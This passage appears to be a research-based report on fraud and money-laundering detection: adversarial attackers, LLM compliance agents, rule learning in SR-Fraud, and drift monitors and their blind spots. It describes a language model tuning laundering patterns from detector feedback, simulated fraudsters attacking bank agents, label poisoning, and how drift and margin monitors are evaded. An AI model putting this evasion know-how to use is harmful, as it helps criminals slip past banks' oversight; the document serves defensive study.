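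Edits the language model made without feedback improved the tree-based model's results, so its general idea of how to hide laundering was not a reliable guide. With feedback, its edits made both detectors worse. Edits made using feedback from the tree-based model also worked against the graph network, lowering its F1 to 0.48. A launderer who could practise on a copy of some other monitor might therefore arrive at a bank with patterns that already worked, and the bank would see few failed attempts.

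AUC, a common measure of accuracy, showed little of the damage. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random criminal payment above a random honest one. The graph network's AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, because nearly all honest payments are easy to rank. A bank that tracked only AUC could therefore overlook a large fall in F1.

A major limitation of these results is that the simulated attacker had advantages real criminals lack. It learned from the detector's accuracy scores, which the researchers could calculate because they knew which payments were criminal. No bank gives customers comparable information. Extra accounts were also free in the simulation, while a real network has to find another mule for each one.

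Chen and colleagues also found that adding customer profiles improved the average precision of all four graph detectors they tested on their own synthetic dataset. Average precision is another measure of how many of the riskiest-rated payments are truly criminal, and for one detector it rose from 0.29 to 0.32. Real customers write part of their own profiles, so a bank should give more weight to the parts it has verified.

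### What this means for compliance agents

An agent that reviews alerts depends on the detector that raises them. If every payment the neural network blocked in FRAUD-RLA became an alert, the agent would receive 84 of the first 300 attempts, probably as separate cases, and would never see the 216 that succeeded.

An attacker could also try to learn how the agent itself makes decisions. This would be easiest at account opening, where answers come quickly. Variation in the agent's answers between runs would slow the attacker's learning, but its language model stays the same between updates, like the detectors in FRAUD-RLA. Refusing 255 applicants does not change how the agent judges the next one unless the bank changes its instructions or gives it the earlier cases.

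The contrast between the forest and the network suggests a test that a bank could run now. The bank would take cases in which the ledger or the company register points clearly to crime, keep that evidence fixed, and vary only what the customer supplied, such as the explanation and the description of the business. If the agent's recommendation often changes, it has the network's weakness of letting the customer's material outweigh reliable evidence.

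The closest published experiment with language model agents is *FraudBench*, by Pai and Xian (2026) of the software company LeanMCP. It is separate from the benchmark of the same name by Zeng and colleagues. Pai and Xian tested customer service agents that could change account details and move money at a fictional bank. Another language model played a dishonest caller who pursued a scripted goal and changed tactics during the conversation. Four models each stopped between 49% and 65% of 107 attacks. They did worst on requests involving money mules, where each stopped one or two of nine attacks.

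Seventeen of the attacks took several steps, and the agent had to remember that an earlier failure or admission made a later, ordinary-looking request unsafe. The four agents each stopped between 4 and 9 of these. The best agent's overall score also fell from 65% to 51% when it had to find the relevant bank policy itself. Each attack ran once, and a language model graded the transcripts, so small differences between the agents mean little. The tests included no honest callers, so they don't show how many the agents would have turned away. None of the four agents was among the strongest models of late 2026.

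The caller could adapt within a conversation but carried nothing it learned into the next. FRAUD-RLA's attacker made only one payment per round but kept its memory for thousands of rounds. Nobody appears to have tested a compliance agent against an attacker that remembers earlier applications and sees only what a real bank would reveal. Such a test should count refusals and used-up identities as well as successes, because refusals are the bank's first chance to notice the attack. In one version of the test, the bank should update the agent partway through, to measure how much the attacker must relearn.

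## A language model agent replayed through a real fraud burst

No such test exists yet, but researchers at Ohio State University and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have run a language model agent on real fraud in the order it happened. For *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, September 2026), they replayed 16,140 Coinbase payments from nine weeks, 813 of them fraudulent. In each week, the system could use only outcomes from at least two weeks earlier, to imitate the delay before a real payment firm learns which payments were fraudulent.

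The sample contains all the confirmed fraud but only some of the honest payments, so its 5% fraud rate is higher than Coinbase's real one. Every payment had passed the company's existing defences. The fraudsters may have adapted to those defences, but they could not respond to the new agent, because it was not making decisions at the time. The study covers payment fraud, where victims complain, so applying its results to money laundering is an inference.

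### A fixed model and a changing set of rules

SR-Fraud includes a fixed language model. For each payment, the model receives the payment's details, up to 15 of the user's most recent payments, and a summary of their timing, amounts and channels. It replies with a risk level from 1 to 5 and no explanation, and the system blocks the payment at 4 or 5. A typical reply took 1.3 seconds. Letting the model reason at length first raised this to 47 seconds, which is too slow for approving payments.

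The other part runs once a week, away from live payments. A second agent studies the confirmed errors and proposes conditions that might separate fraud from legitimate payments, such as amounts above a certain figure. Ordinary code combines the conditions into rules and tests the rules on confirmed outcomes. A rule that passes can block a payment scored 3 or release one scored 4, but it can't affect payments with any other score.

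The tests allow for small samples. Suppose a proposed rule would have blocked eight more payments, four of them fraudulent. Its precision is 50%, but with so few payments the code uses a cautious lower estimate of about 33%. If 31% of the model's existing blocks are correct, the new rule's estimate must be at least 15% higher than that rate, or about 36%, so the code rejects the rule. With five frauds among the eight, the lower estimate rises to 45% and the rule passes this test. It must also match no more than 2% of honest payments. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, the code ran 9,789 checks over the nine weeks and admitted eight rules.

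### The burst in week 8

In the eighth week, someone launched a coordinated attack with many small payments, 206 of which were later confirmed as fraud. Tan and colleagues looked separately at 55 high-value frauds from the whole period. They compared each system with CatBoost, a conventional model made of decision trees, which they trained once and set to block 5% of payments. The table shows how much each system's recall differed from CatBoost's, with the approximate number of frauds in brackets.

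| System | Burst (206 frauds) | High-value frauds (55) |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, retrained monthly | +9.2 points (19 more) | −3.7 points (2 fewer) |
| Language model alone | +38.4 points (79 more) | −16.4 points (9 fewer) |
| Language model with rules | +41.7 points (86 more) | +10.9 points (6 more) |

The language model recognised the burst from the users' recent payments. It had no confirmed examples of this attack to learn from, because the outcomes from week 8 became usable only after the replay ended. Its instructions did include a general warning that a burst of card testing can make a history look deceptively consistent. Retraining CatBoost helped less because even its latest version was older than the attack.

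The rules accounted for the improvement on high-value fraud, where the language model alone did worse than the conventional model. However, most of the benefit came from rules the system had built from older data before the replay began. When the researchers kept those first rules and switched off the weekly updates, recall fell by only half a point, or about four frauds, and the share of stolen value caught fell by 4.3 points. The replay is therefore better evidence for checking rules against past fraud than for learning new ones week by week.

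The burst also accounts for most of the full system's overall lead. Over the nine weeks, the full system caught about 100 more frauds than the CatBoost model trained once, and 86 of those were in the burst. Retraining CatBoost caught about 33 more, 19 of them in the burst. Among the other 607 frauds, the full system and the retrained CatBoost each caught about 14 more than the model trained once, while the language model alone caught about 38 fewer.

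The full system's lead also came partly from blocking more payments, 6.08% against 5% for the retrained CatBoost. When Tan and colleagues let CatBoost block the same number, the full system's lead in recall shrank to 3.7 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 10.4). During the burst, the lead was still about 24 points. But this was one attack, and the 206 payments may have come from far fewer users, so another burst could give a quite different result.

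The paper gives only differences from CatBoost, but these and the block rates are enough to estimate the totals. CatBoost, trained once, caught roughly 32% of the fraud, and the full system caught roughly 44%. Even the best version missed more than half of the fraud in the sample, all of which had already got past Coinbase's other defences.

Newer language models didn't do better. Without rules, Sonnet 4.6's recall was 5 points above CatBoost's, but its successor Sonnet 5's was 17 points below. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also caught less fraud than the older models they replaced. Newer versions of all these models have since come out, but the result is a good reason to replay past attacks before changing the model in a live system.

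### New accounts are the weak spot

The language model can compare a payment with the user's past behaviour only if the user has a history. The full system's advantage over the retrained CatBoost grew steadily with the number of earlier payments the user had made.

| Earlier payments by the user | Frauds | Recall compared with retrained CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, including none | 813 | +8.1 points |
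| At least one | 516 | +16.9 points |
| At least two | 346 | +24.0 points |
| At least three | 223 | +26.5 points |

In the first two rows, the full system caught about 66 more frauds than the retrained CatBoost in total, but about 87 more among users with at least one earlier payment. It must therefore have caught about 21 fewer of the 297 frauds by new users, those with no earlier payment, which made up more than a third of all the fraud.

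Tan and colleagues tested whether the model used the content of a user's history by replacing it with a random stranger's. Among payments by users who had made at least three before, the model blocked 4.5% with the real history, 1.9% with no history, and 60.6% with the stranger's. A criminal who takes over an established account may therefore stand out, because the new payments don't match the owner's earlier ones. An honest customer might also stand out if the bank has mixed up their records with someone else's.

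A mule network that keeps opening replacement accounts would avoid much of this scrutiny. Compliance agents face the same problem at account opening, because the applicant has no payment history. A bank could use a conventional model for new customers' payments and the language model for customers with a history. Criminals could respond by letting accounts build up a record before using them, but that would at least delay them.

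The replay may also have made users' histories more informative than they would be in live use, because payments the agent would have blocked still appeared in them when it assessed later payments. During the burst, the model's input could therefore include a run of suspicious payments that a live system would have interrupted. Tan and colleagues expect the effect to be limited because Coinbase usually bars a user after confirmed fraud, but confirmation takes time.

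### Unverified notes

Reflexion is a simpler way for software to learn from its mistakes. The language model writes notes about what it got wrong, and these go straight into its later instructions. Tan and colleagues gave this version the same kinds of evidence and the same two-week delay, but no code checked the notes. The table shows the share of payments each version blocked.

| Language model | No memory | Unverified notes | Verified rules |
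|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 41.4% | 6.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 5.1% | 32.2% | 4.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | 14.8% | 6.1% |

With notes, GPT-5.4 caught about 57% of the fraud, but blocking the same number of payments at random would have caught 41%. About 93% of the payments it blocked were legitimate. The notes had accumulated broad warnings that applied to many ordinary customers.

The notes did less harm when the researchers blocked only payments that Sonnet 4.6 scored 5. With that rule, the version with notes blocked 4.3% of payments and had slightly better precision than the full system, though it caught less fraud. The researchers also gave the reflection prompt as few safeguards as possible, to isolate the effect of verification. A more careful prompt might have produced better notes.

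Research on other kinds of agents suggests why written lessons go wrong. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 355 cases, from household simulations to customer service, in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved three times without memory. A language model judged that 52% of the failures came from following a remembered lesson, most often a wrong one. The agent had learned from records that showed whether a task succeeded but not which step had mattered, so it had to guess. Fraud labels have the same limitation, since a complaint confirms that a payment was fraudulent but doesn't show which of its features should have raised suspicion.

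Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by linking each lesson to the record it came from, so that the agent could check it. With the links, the agent failed at 4.5% of the tasks it could normally solve, compared with 6.5% when it had the same lessons without links. A compliance agent could similarly store the case numbers behind each lesson, which would also let an analyst see how many customers the lesson is based on.

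Deleting a mistaken rule from an agent's memory may not remove it for good. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how such a rule affects an agent's actions, and how the records of those actions then lead the agent to infer the rule again. Suppose a bank's agent notes that phone resellers who send invoices are low-risk, and clears Renner and ten others on that basis. If someone deletes the note but leaves the eleven cases on file as harmless, the agent may study them and write the note again. To prevent this, the bank would have to find the cases that the note influenced and exclude them from the agent's evidence until someone had reviewed them.

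### Blocked payments have no known outcome

A bank can check its rules against outcomes only for payments it lets through. When the system blocks a payment, no victim complains, so the bank can't tell whether it stopped a fraud or blocked an honest customer's payment. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes the same gap at account opening, where a bank never learns what a rejected applicant would have done. In the paper's simulation, a system that seemed to wrongly flag 5% of honest applicants was flagging many more.

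The gap can look like criminals adapting. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's talk about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, describes a model that performed well and a second one, trained the same way a year later, that performed much worse. The main cause was that the first model had blocked much of the fraud the second needed to learn from, although a change in fraudsters' methods was the more obvious explanation.

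Stripe's remedy was to let a small random share of suspicious payments through. In Manapat's example, a model would block 100,000 of a million payments, but the company lets 5% of the 100,000 through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Because the sample is 5%, each fraud in it represents 20, so the model must have flagged about 80,000 frauds. It also approved 10,000 frauds, so its recall is about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. The company could have stopped the 4,000 frauds it let through to measure this. It can reduce that number by releasing more payments near the blocking threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores.

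This would not work well for laundering. The law forbids banks to release some payments, such as those to a person under sanctions. Even when releasing a payment is legal, the bank learns little from it unless an investigator then examines the payment, because nobody complains about a laundered payment.

Random checks by analysts are the alternative, but they take up time that automation was supposed to save. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) simulated these checks on online payments whose outcomes arrived three days late. When analysts checked 10% of payments at random, they had to review 23% of all payments in total, including those too uncertain to automate. Checking only 5% raised the total to 27%, because the system had too little evidence to justify automatic approval. Checking 30% raised it to 38%. Deng also proved that old outcomes can't guarantee the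 current error rate unless one assumes a limit on how fast fraud changes, which is hard to defend when criminals adapt.

To decide which payments scored 4 are safe to release, SR-Fraud uses the outcomes of similar payments scored 3, which the system allowed, in place of the missing ones. Tan and colleagues could test this substitute because every payment in their sample had really gone through, so they knew the outcomes that a live system would have lacked. With the true outcomes, the code chose a slightly narrower release rule of the same kind, and recall was 2.7 points higher. The system therefore missed about 22 more frauds with the substitute, which is tolerable, but nobody was trying to exploit it.

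### Could criminals steer the rules?

Nobody has tested whether an adversary could influence what SR-Fraud learns, but spammers have tried to do this to Gmail's filter. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large campaigns between late 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate so that the filter would learn to accept it. Zeng and colleagues cite a study of insurance claims in which reversing only 5% of the labels cut a fraud detector's recall from 88% to 47%.

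SR-Fraud's labels come mostly from customers' complaints, so someone who controls many accounts could in principle make a fraudulent pattern look harmless by withholding complaints, or an honest one look fraudulent by filing them. The design limits the damage by applying rules only to payments scored 3 or 4. The code also discards any condition that is not on a fixed list of features, so text planted in a payment can't become a rule. A new blocking rule must have matched at least ten frauds in data from before the replay. This makes such rules hard to fake, but it prevents the system from adding one for a type of fraud that is absent from the older data.

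Release rules need more caution because a mistaken rule lets fraud through and because these rules depend on the substitute outcomes. The code counts payments to decide whether a rule has enough support, so a few busy users could supply much of the evidence. A bank could count unrelated customers instead. Bursztein recommends a similar cap on how much any one source contributes to training, and a fixed set of known attacks that every new version must catch before it goes live. SR-Fraud's design also lets a person approve each week's changes, but nobody did so in the replay.

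A launderer would not need to fake complaints, because a wrongly cleared alert already stays on file as harmless. A bank testing new rules should therefore not treat an agent's clearances as confirmed outcomes.

### FraudFox, which changes the weights

According to Butler and colleagues, FraudFox, the Amazon system, combines the scores of several existing fraud indicators and adapts by changing the weight of each, without writing any rules. When the outcome of an order becomes known, it adjusts the weights to reduce the error, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as new measurements arrive. An indicator that stops predicting fraud gradually loses influence.

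The system then either passes an order or sends it to an investigator, whichever has the higher expected profit. Suppose an investigation costs $10, annoying an honest customer costs another $20, and the shop earns 10% on a sale but loses the other 90% of the price to a fraud. Passing a $50 order is better if the chance of fraud is below 50%. For a $500 order, the limit is about 15%. These limits form a curve when plotted against price.

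Butler and colleagues expect fraudsters who probe the system to end up just below this curve, much as cash deposits bunch below $10,000. FraudFox therefore learns most from orders near the curve, with an order's weight falling exponentially with distance. It also gives data gradually less weight as it ages, so that recent tactics count for more.

The published evidence for FraudFox is thin. A chart shows lower fraud losses after Amazon introduced it but gives no figures. The researchers also ran a simulation with two indicators, one nearly perfect and the other nearly useless, and swapped their reliability partway through. FraudFox recovered, and recovered faster when it forgot old data, while a version with fixed weights kept making errors. The swap was a single random-looking change, so the simulation didn't test FraudFox against an opponent who responds to it.

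An advantage of FraudFox over SR-Fraud is that it sends suspicious orders to investigators, who can find out whether they were fraudulent. But it can only reweight the indicators it already has, so it may miss an attack that none of them measures. It also has to wait for outcomes, whereas SR-Fraud's language model recognised the burst without them.

Learning most from orders near the curve could also make FraudFox easier to steer, since a probing fraudster would choose to place those orders. Forgetting is a risk too, because a tactic that disappears for long enough may work again when it returns. Neither risk appears in the published tests. A bank with a similar system could guard against the second by regularly replaying old attacks, including ones it has not seen for years, and restoring an indicator's weight if the system no longer catches them.

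## What drift monitors can see before fraud is confirmed

FraudFox adjusts its weights only once the outcome of an order is known, but a bank can compare this month's applications with last year's on the day they arrive. Software that does this is called a drift monitor. It needs no labels, so it can raise an alarm months before anyone confirms a crime, though whether it does depends on what the criminals change.

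### Changed cases and changed meaning

Statisticians write X for everything a bank records about a case and Y for whether the case is criminal. P(X) describes the mix of cases, such as how many applicants are students or how many deposit cash. It can change independently of P(Y|X), the chance that a case with particular features is criminal.

Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 100,000 monthly applications come from phone resellers like Renner, and 10 of those resellers are launderers. If 2,000 resellers apply the next month and 20 are launderers, P(X) has changed but P(Y|X) has not, because a reseller still has a 1% chance of being a launderer. If instead 1,000 apply and 100 are launderers, P(X) is the same but P(Y|X) for resellers has risen from 1% to 10%. A monitor can detect the first change on the day the applications arrive, but it can't detect the second until the bank learns which resellers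 were launderers.

Criminals who imitate ordinary customers mostly cause the second kind of change. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 applications a month, 100 of them from criminals, and its detector flags 500 as unusual, including all 100 from criminals. The criminals then learn to look ordinary. The detector now flags only the other 400, so its recall falls from 100% to zero. But P(X) hardly changes, because only 0.1% of all applications look different from before.

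The number of flags fell by a fifth, though, so a bank tracking it might notice the change. A monitor that summarises all 100,000 applications in one figure would almost certainly not detect it.

### The population stability index

The most common such figure is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check whether current applicants still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. The analyst sorts cases into groups, or bins, and calculates each group's share in a reference period (q) and now (p). The index is the sum over all groups of

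(p − q) · ln(p/q)

No term can be negative, because both factors are positive when a group grows and negative when it shrinks. The index is zero only if every share is unchanged. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) discusses the usual rule of thumb, which treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large change. Many financial firms set their alarm at 0.2.

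Suppose one pattern, such as a particular kind of business giving a particular explanation for its income, rises from 2% to 4% of 100,000 applications.

| Group | q | p | p − q | ln(p/q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.693 | 0.0139 |
| All other applications | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.02 | −0.021 | 0.0004 |

The index is about 0.014, far below the usual alarm levels. It would reach 0.2 only if the pattern grew to about 12% of all applications, six times its original share.

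A simple count gives a very different answer. The bank expected 2,000 applications with the pattern and received 4,000. If applications were independent, the standard deviation would be about 44, so the count is about 45 standard deviations above expectation, too far for chance to explain.

The two results differ because the index measures how much of the population has moved but ignores the number of cases. If the bank had received only 100 applications and those matching the pattern had risen from two to four, the index would still be 0.014, even though a change that small often happens by chance. Du Pisanie and colleagues criticise fixed alarm levels for ignoring both the number of cases and the number of groups.

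*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) addresses this by treating the index as a statistical test with known error rates. With ten groups and 100,000 applications, chance alone would push the index above about 0.0002 in only one month out of 20. An alarm set at that level would certainly catch the doubled pattern. It would also go off nearly every month, because real customers change with the seasons, the economy and the bank's own advertising, and in a sample this large even trivial changes are statistically significant.

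Other summaries have the same weakness as the index. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measuring how much two distributions overlap, which is easier to interpret. But the distributions in the example overlap by 98%, which is misleadingly reassuring.

### Small, targeted counts

To notice a new tactic, a bank should count specific things, such as applications that name the same supplier, accounts that pay the same small company, or identity photos taken on the same table. The bunching test for cash deposits is one such count. Each count should have its own expected range, based on how much it varied in earlier weeks.

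Counting many patterns creates false alarms. With 1,000 patterns and an alarm at three standard deviations, chance would produce about one false alarm a week. At five standard deviations it would produce almost none, and the doubled pattern would still stand out. The harder problem is that somebody has to think of a pattern before it can be counted. Software can help by listing every supplier, payee or phrase whose count has jumped, even when nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

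Grouping can also hide a change. If the bank puts all deposits between $5,000 and $10,000 in one group, they could all move to $9,900 and the index would stay at zero. Du Pisanie and colleagues advise checking the ungrouped data as well. They also warn that two shifts can cancel out. If one makes customers look riskier and another makes them look safer, the average risk score may not move, so a stable average is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

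### Two tests of monitoring without labels

Oleg Solozobov, an independent researcher, published two papers in April 2026 on what a firm can learn before its labels arrive. The first, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, lists seven kinds of substitute signal, each with a known weakness.

| Signal | What it tracks | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | The spread of the model's risk scores | Criminals whose cases get ordinary scores |
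| Inputs | The spread of each feature | Changed meaning behind unchanged features |
| Uncertainty | How confident the model is | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement | Whether several models give the same answer | Tactics that mislead all of them |
| Operations | Manual reviews, complaints and overrides | Slow to react, and staffing changes look similar |
| Early outcomes | Final results estimated from the first to arrive | Early cases may differ from later ones |
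| Substitute labels | Approximate labels from rules or other data | Criminals can learn to satisfy the substitute |

The third signal can mislead. Some firms estimate a model's accuracy from the probabilities it assigns. If the model gives each of 1,000 payments a 1% chance of fraud, the estimate assumes that ten are fraudulent. If imitators have raised the true number to 50 but the model still assigns 1% to each payment, the estimate stays at ten. Solozobov notes that such estimates usually become too optimistic when an accurate estimate matters most.

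Solozobov tested the first three signals on 590,540 online payments from a public dataset covering 182 days. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and monitored the next five 30-day periods, with three kinds of artificial drift.

- In the first, random noise altered three features of the payments. The monitors detected it in five periods out of five.
- In the second, the noise came with some flipped labels. The monitors again detected it in all five.
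- In the third, the features stayed the same, and a growing share of the frauds was relabelled as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate in the last period was 0.2% instead of 3.4%. The monitors detected it in none.

The third result was certain in advance because the monitors use only features and scores, and Solozobov changed only labels. Every reading was therefore the same as it would have been without drift. The result illustrates a mathematical limit, but it doesn't show how often real criminals cause this kind of drift.

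The two perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because the noise altered payments in general, whereas fraudsters can alter only their own. The noise pushed the index for the features to between 12.9 and 15.1, more than 50 times the alarm level of 0.25. About 3.5% of the payments in this data were fraudulent. If all of those moved at once from one of ten equal groups to another, the index would be about 0.026, roughly a tenth of the alarm level. Solozobov suggests that detecting mixed drift may be enough for transaction monitoring, because attackers there typically change the features of their payments too. They may well do so, but the experiment doesn't show that the monitors would detect a change that small.

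The second paper, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), uses 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a model on the 2008 loans and left it unchanged while four monitors compared each later year with 2008.

Here, ordinary changes in borrowers were enough to set off the alarms. Two of the four monitors fired in 2009 and 2010. In 2011 a third also fired and the combined alarm reached "critical", and from 2012 all four fired every year. When Solozobov added artificial noise to the features, the combined alarm changed in only one year, because it was already at its maximum in most of the others.

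The individual readings did change with the noise, but a bank could not have used the difference. In 2013 the index for the features was 1.89 without noise and 1.94 with it. Solozobov could compare the two because the experiment included both versions of the year. A bank has only one version, and it could not tell from a reading of 1.94 whether something was wrong or borrowers had changed since 2008. A firm that regularly updated its model and its reference period would get fewer alarms, but it might then come to treat a slow attack as normal.

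Flipping only the labels, for up to a quarter of the loans, again changed none of the readings. Solozobov concludes that no monitor of this kind can detect criminals who keep P(X) the same, and that firms also need to check true outcomes regularly. The paper names disagreement between models as the most promising signal against such criminals but does not test it.

### Counting cases near the boundary

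Most changes in P(X) don't make a fraud model less accurate. If the bank opens a branch near a university, it gets more student customers, but the model may judge them as accurately as before. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) proposed a monitor that ignores such changes. It counts only the cases close to the model's decision boundary, the line between those it accepts and those it rejects. The zone around the boundary is called the margin, and the method is known as margin monitoring.

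A well-trained model leaves few cases in its margin, the region near the boundary where it is least certain. If more cases start to land there, the boundary probably no longer separates the two groups well, and somebody should check some labels. For models without an obvious margin, Sethi and Kantardzic trained many small models on different sets of features and counted the cases on which they disagreed. The method raised far fewer false alarms than monitors of the features alone and did about as well as a monitor that had every label. An oversensitive monitor is also a security risk, because an adversary could deliberately trigger it to waste analysts' time.

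The weakness is that a careful attacker has no reason to stay near the model's decision boundary. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) simulated an attacker who first probed a model, then kept only attacks that seemed likely to pass comfortably. In this kind of adversarial drift, only the malicious cases change, and they change in response to the model in use.

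The researchers tested this on four datasets, including phishing websites and the mouse movements of people and bots, but no bank data. Each stream had 20,000 cases, half of them malicious, and the main attack began halfway through. Margin monitoring missed all four attacks. Average accuracy over the whole stream was 69% to 74%, compared with 94% to 98% for a system that saw every label immediately. Since accuracy was high in the first half, nearly all the attacks in the second half must have succeeded.

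Sethi and Kantardzic then split the features between two models. Only the first made decisions, so probing could not reveal which of the second's features mattered. Attackers learned to get past the first model but not the second, and the two began to disagree. A monitor that tracked this disagreement caught all four attacks, and the system needed labels for only 2.5 to 5% of cases. When the attacker returned five times on each dataset, the monitor raised five to seven alarms, so a few were false. Hiding a quarter of the features worked about as well as hiding half.

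The hidden model works because it changes which data the bank monitors. Criminals can imitate ordinary customers only in the ways they know about. If the bank also records something they haven't learned to copy, such as the time between logins, a change that was invisible in the old data becomes visible.

This would be harder at a bank, partly because criminals are far rarer there than in the experiment. If two models normally disagree on 3% of 100,000 cases, 100 additional disagreements are less than two standard deviations above normal and would pass unnoticed. The increase is easier to detect if the monitor counts only cases that the first model accepts and the second flags as suspicious. If there are usually 500 of those, 100 more would be about 4.5 standard deviations above normal.

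Second, a bank can't ignore evidence of crime just to keep its hidden model secret. Once it refuses customers because of that model, they can start to learn what the model detects. The bank could still use the disagreements to choose cases for human review, so customers would see fewer and slower responses.

### Changes that comparisons over time can miss

Even a change in P(X) can escape detection. Most drift detectors compare two windows of time, such as this week and last week. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves exactly which changes these detectors miss. They compare averages over whole windows, so they miss changes that average out within them. The proof assumes unlimited data, but simulations with 1,000 data points matched its predictions almost perfectly.

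A bank that runs several detectors with different window lengths will miss fewer changes, because a change goes unnoticed only if every detector misses it. Window length also determines which harmless cycles trigger false alarms. On data from a water network, day-long windows raised alarms at weekends, while week-long windows mainly detected the leak the researchers were looking for. Paydays would cause similar false alarms at a bank.

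Hinder and colleagues also point out that monitors that check one feature at a time miss changes in how features combine. Suppose 10% of a bank's customers are students, 10% deposit a lot of cash, and at first 1% fit both descriptions. If that share rises to 5% while the two totals stay the same, the index for each feature is exactly zero, even though the number of students with large cash deposits has risen from 1,000 to 5,000 per 100,000 customers. FinCEN lists that combination as a warning sign for money mules, and counting those customers directly would reveal the change at once.

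Checking more windows and more combinations can close these gaps, but it cannot close the one in Solozobov's experiments, because no analysis of the same inputs can reveal a change in P(Y|X) alone.

### Comparing an account with its neighbours

An imitator can copy an ordinary account's features more easily than its relationships. Bayram and Cordy (2026) use this idea in *Feature-Context Consistency* to build a detector that compares each account with the average of the accounts it deals with. Honest accounts tend to resemble their partners in predictable ways, and the detector learns that pattern from accounts nobody has reported, without needing examples of fraud.

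Bayram and Cordy tested the detector on about 153,000 Ethereum wallets, with simulated attackers added. With the alarm set so that 5% of legitimate wallets would trigger it, the detector caught between 97% and 100% of each type of attacker. The most relevant type copied the features of legitimate wallets but had random partners. The detector caught all of these attackers, while a version that ignored partners caught 11%. After the researchers let the features of all wallets drift for 20 steps, the detector's false alarm rate was still about 6%. In the version that ignored partners, nearly every legitimate wallet eventually set off an alarm.

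The method is best suited to catching criminals who arrive without a history, but mules often have one. A student who lends out an account has usually also used it to pay friends, a landlord and a university. Bayram and Cordy found that detection fell below 50% once a little over half of an attacker's surroundings looked legitimate. The detector also depends on clean training data. When 10% of the wallets labelled legitimate were fraudulent, it caught only 39% of the attackers who had linked themselves to well-connected legitimate wallets, down from 97%. A bank that trained it on cleared cases would run the same risk, because some of those cases may be undetected fraud.

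A 5% false alarm rate is also high for a bank. If attackers were as common as the known phishing wallets in this data, at 0.7%, only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

### What to monitor in a language model agent

None of these studies monitored a language model agent, so the following is an inference from how the monitors work. An agent reads free text, which is hard to sort into groups, but it leaves records that are easy to count.

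| Record | Change worth checking | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | The agent gives mixed answers on more cases when it repeats them | A new kind of honest customer |
| Reasons for clearing | One reason becomes much more common | A seasonal business |
| Tool calls | More searches return nothing, or the agent clears cases after fewer calls | A register is out of service |
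| Requests for documents | More first replies satisfy the agent | The bank now words its requests better |
| Second model | The agent clears more cases that the second model would escalate | A change in either model |

The first row is a version of margin monitoring. An agent's stated confidence may be a poor guide to how close a case was to the decision boundary, since language models' scores tend to cluster at the extremes, as they did in the Federal Reserve study of sanctions screening. Running each case in a sample five times gives a better estimate. A case that the agent escalates twice and clears three times is near the boundary. As with other models, this check won't detect a criminal who has found a story that always works.

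Such a story is more likely to appear in the agent's reasons for clearing. The bank can require the agent to choose its main reason from a fixed list and to record specific details, such as a supplier's name, in separate fields. If "sale of used phones" is usually the main reason for 40 clearances a month and rises to 90, the count is about eight standard deviations above normal. The stated reason may not be what drove the decision, but an analyst can still use a sudden rise to choose which files to read.

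Replies to document requests can show that customers are learning. If the share of first replies that satisfy the agent rises from 60% to 75%, either the bank has made its requests clearer or applicants have found out what the agent accepts. Comparing the new replies with one another would help show which, because honest customers should not all send similar invoices.

For the last row, the second model should use different evidence, such as the ledger, the login records and the company register. A model that is never given the customer's letter is close to the hidden model of Sethi and Kantardzic.

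All these records depend on what the agent reads. If a criminal's file is identical to an honest customer's, the agent will treat the two alike and none of the counts will change.

### When the system has changed, not the customers

The counts in the table also depend on the agent itself. If it escalates 12% of alerts one month and 9% the next, criminals may have learned how to avoid escalation. But the drop could also have happened because the bank switched to a new model, reworded a policy or connected a different search engine. A provider might even update a hosted model without the bank noticing.

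Credit models have a milder form of this problem. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a score that counts recent credit enquiries. If a new lender checks everyone in the market for an advertising campaign, every customer has one more enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

The bank can separate the two explanations with a fixed replay set, which is a stored sample of old cases with everything the agent read at the time, including documents and search results. It runs the old and new versions of the agent on these cases. The customers in a stored case can't adapt, so any difference between the versions must come from the system. If the old version is still available, the bank can also run it on new cases, which holds the system constant and lets the customers vary. Here is how the results might look with 2,000 old and 2,000 new alerts.

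| Share escalated | Old cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 12.0% | 11.7% |
| New version | 9.4% | 9.0% |

The update explains most of the fall. Its effect, shown down each column, is about 2.6 percentage points. The effect of different customers, shown along each row, is only 0.3 or 0.4 points.

Comparing the two versions is much more precise than comparing old and new customers, because both versions are run on the same old cases and the bank can list every decision that changed. If the new version cleared 70 cases that the old one had escalated, and escalated 18 that the old one had cleared, an analyst can read those 88 files and decide which version was right. The customer comparison uses different cases, and with 2,000 in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of a percentage point. The bank would need far more cases to rule out a small change in the customers.

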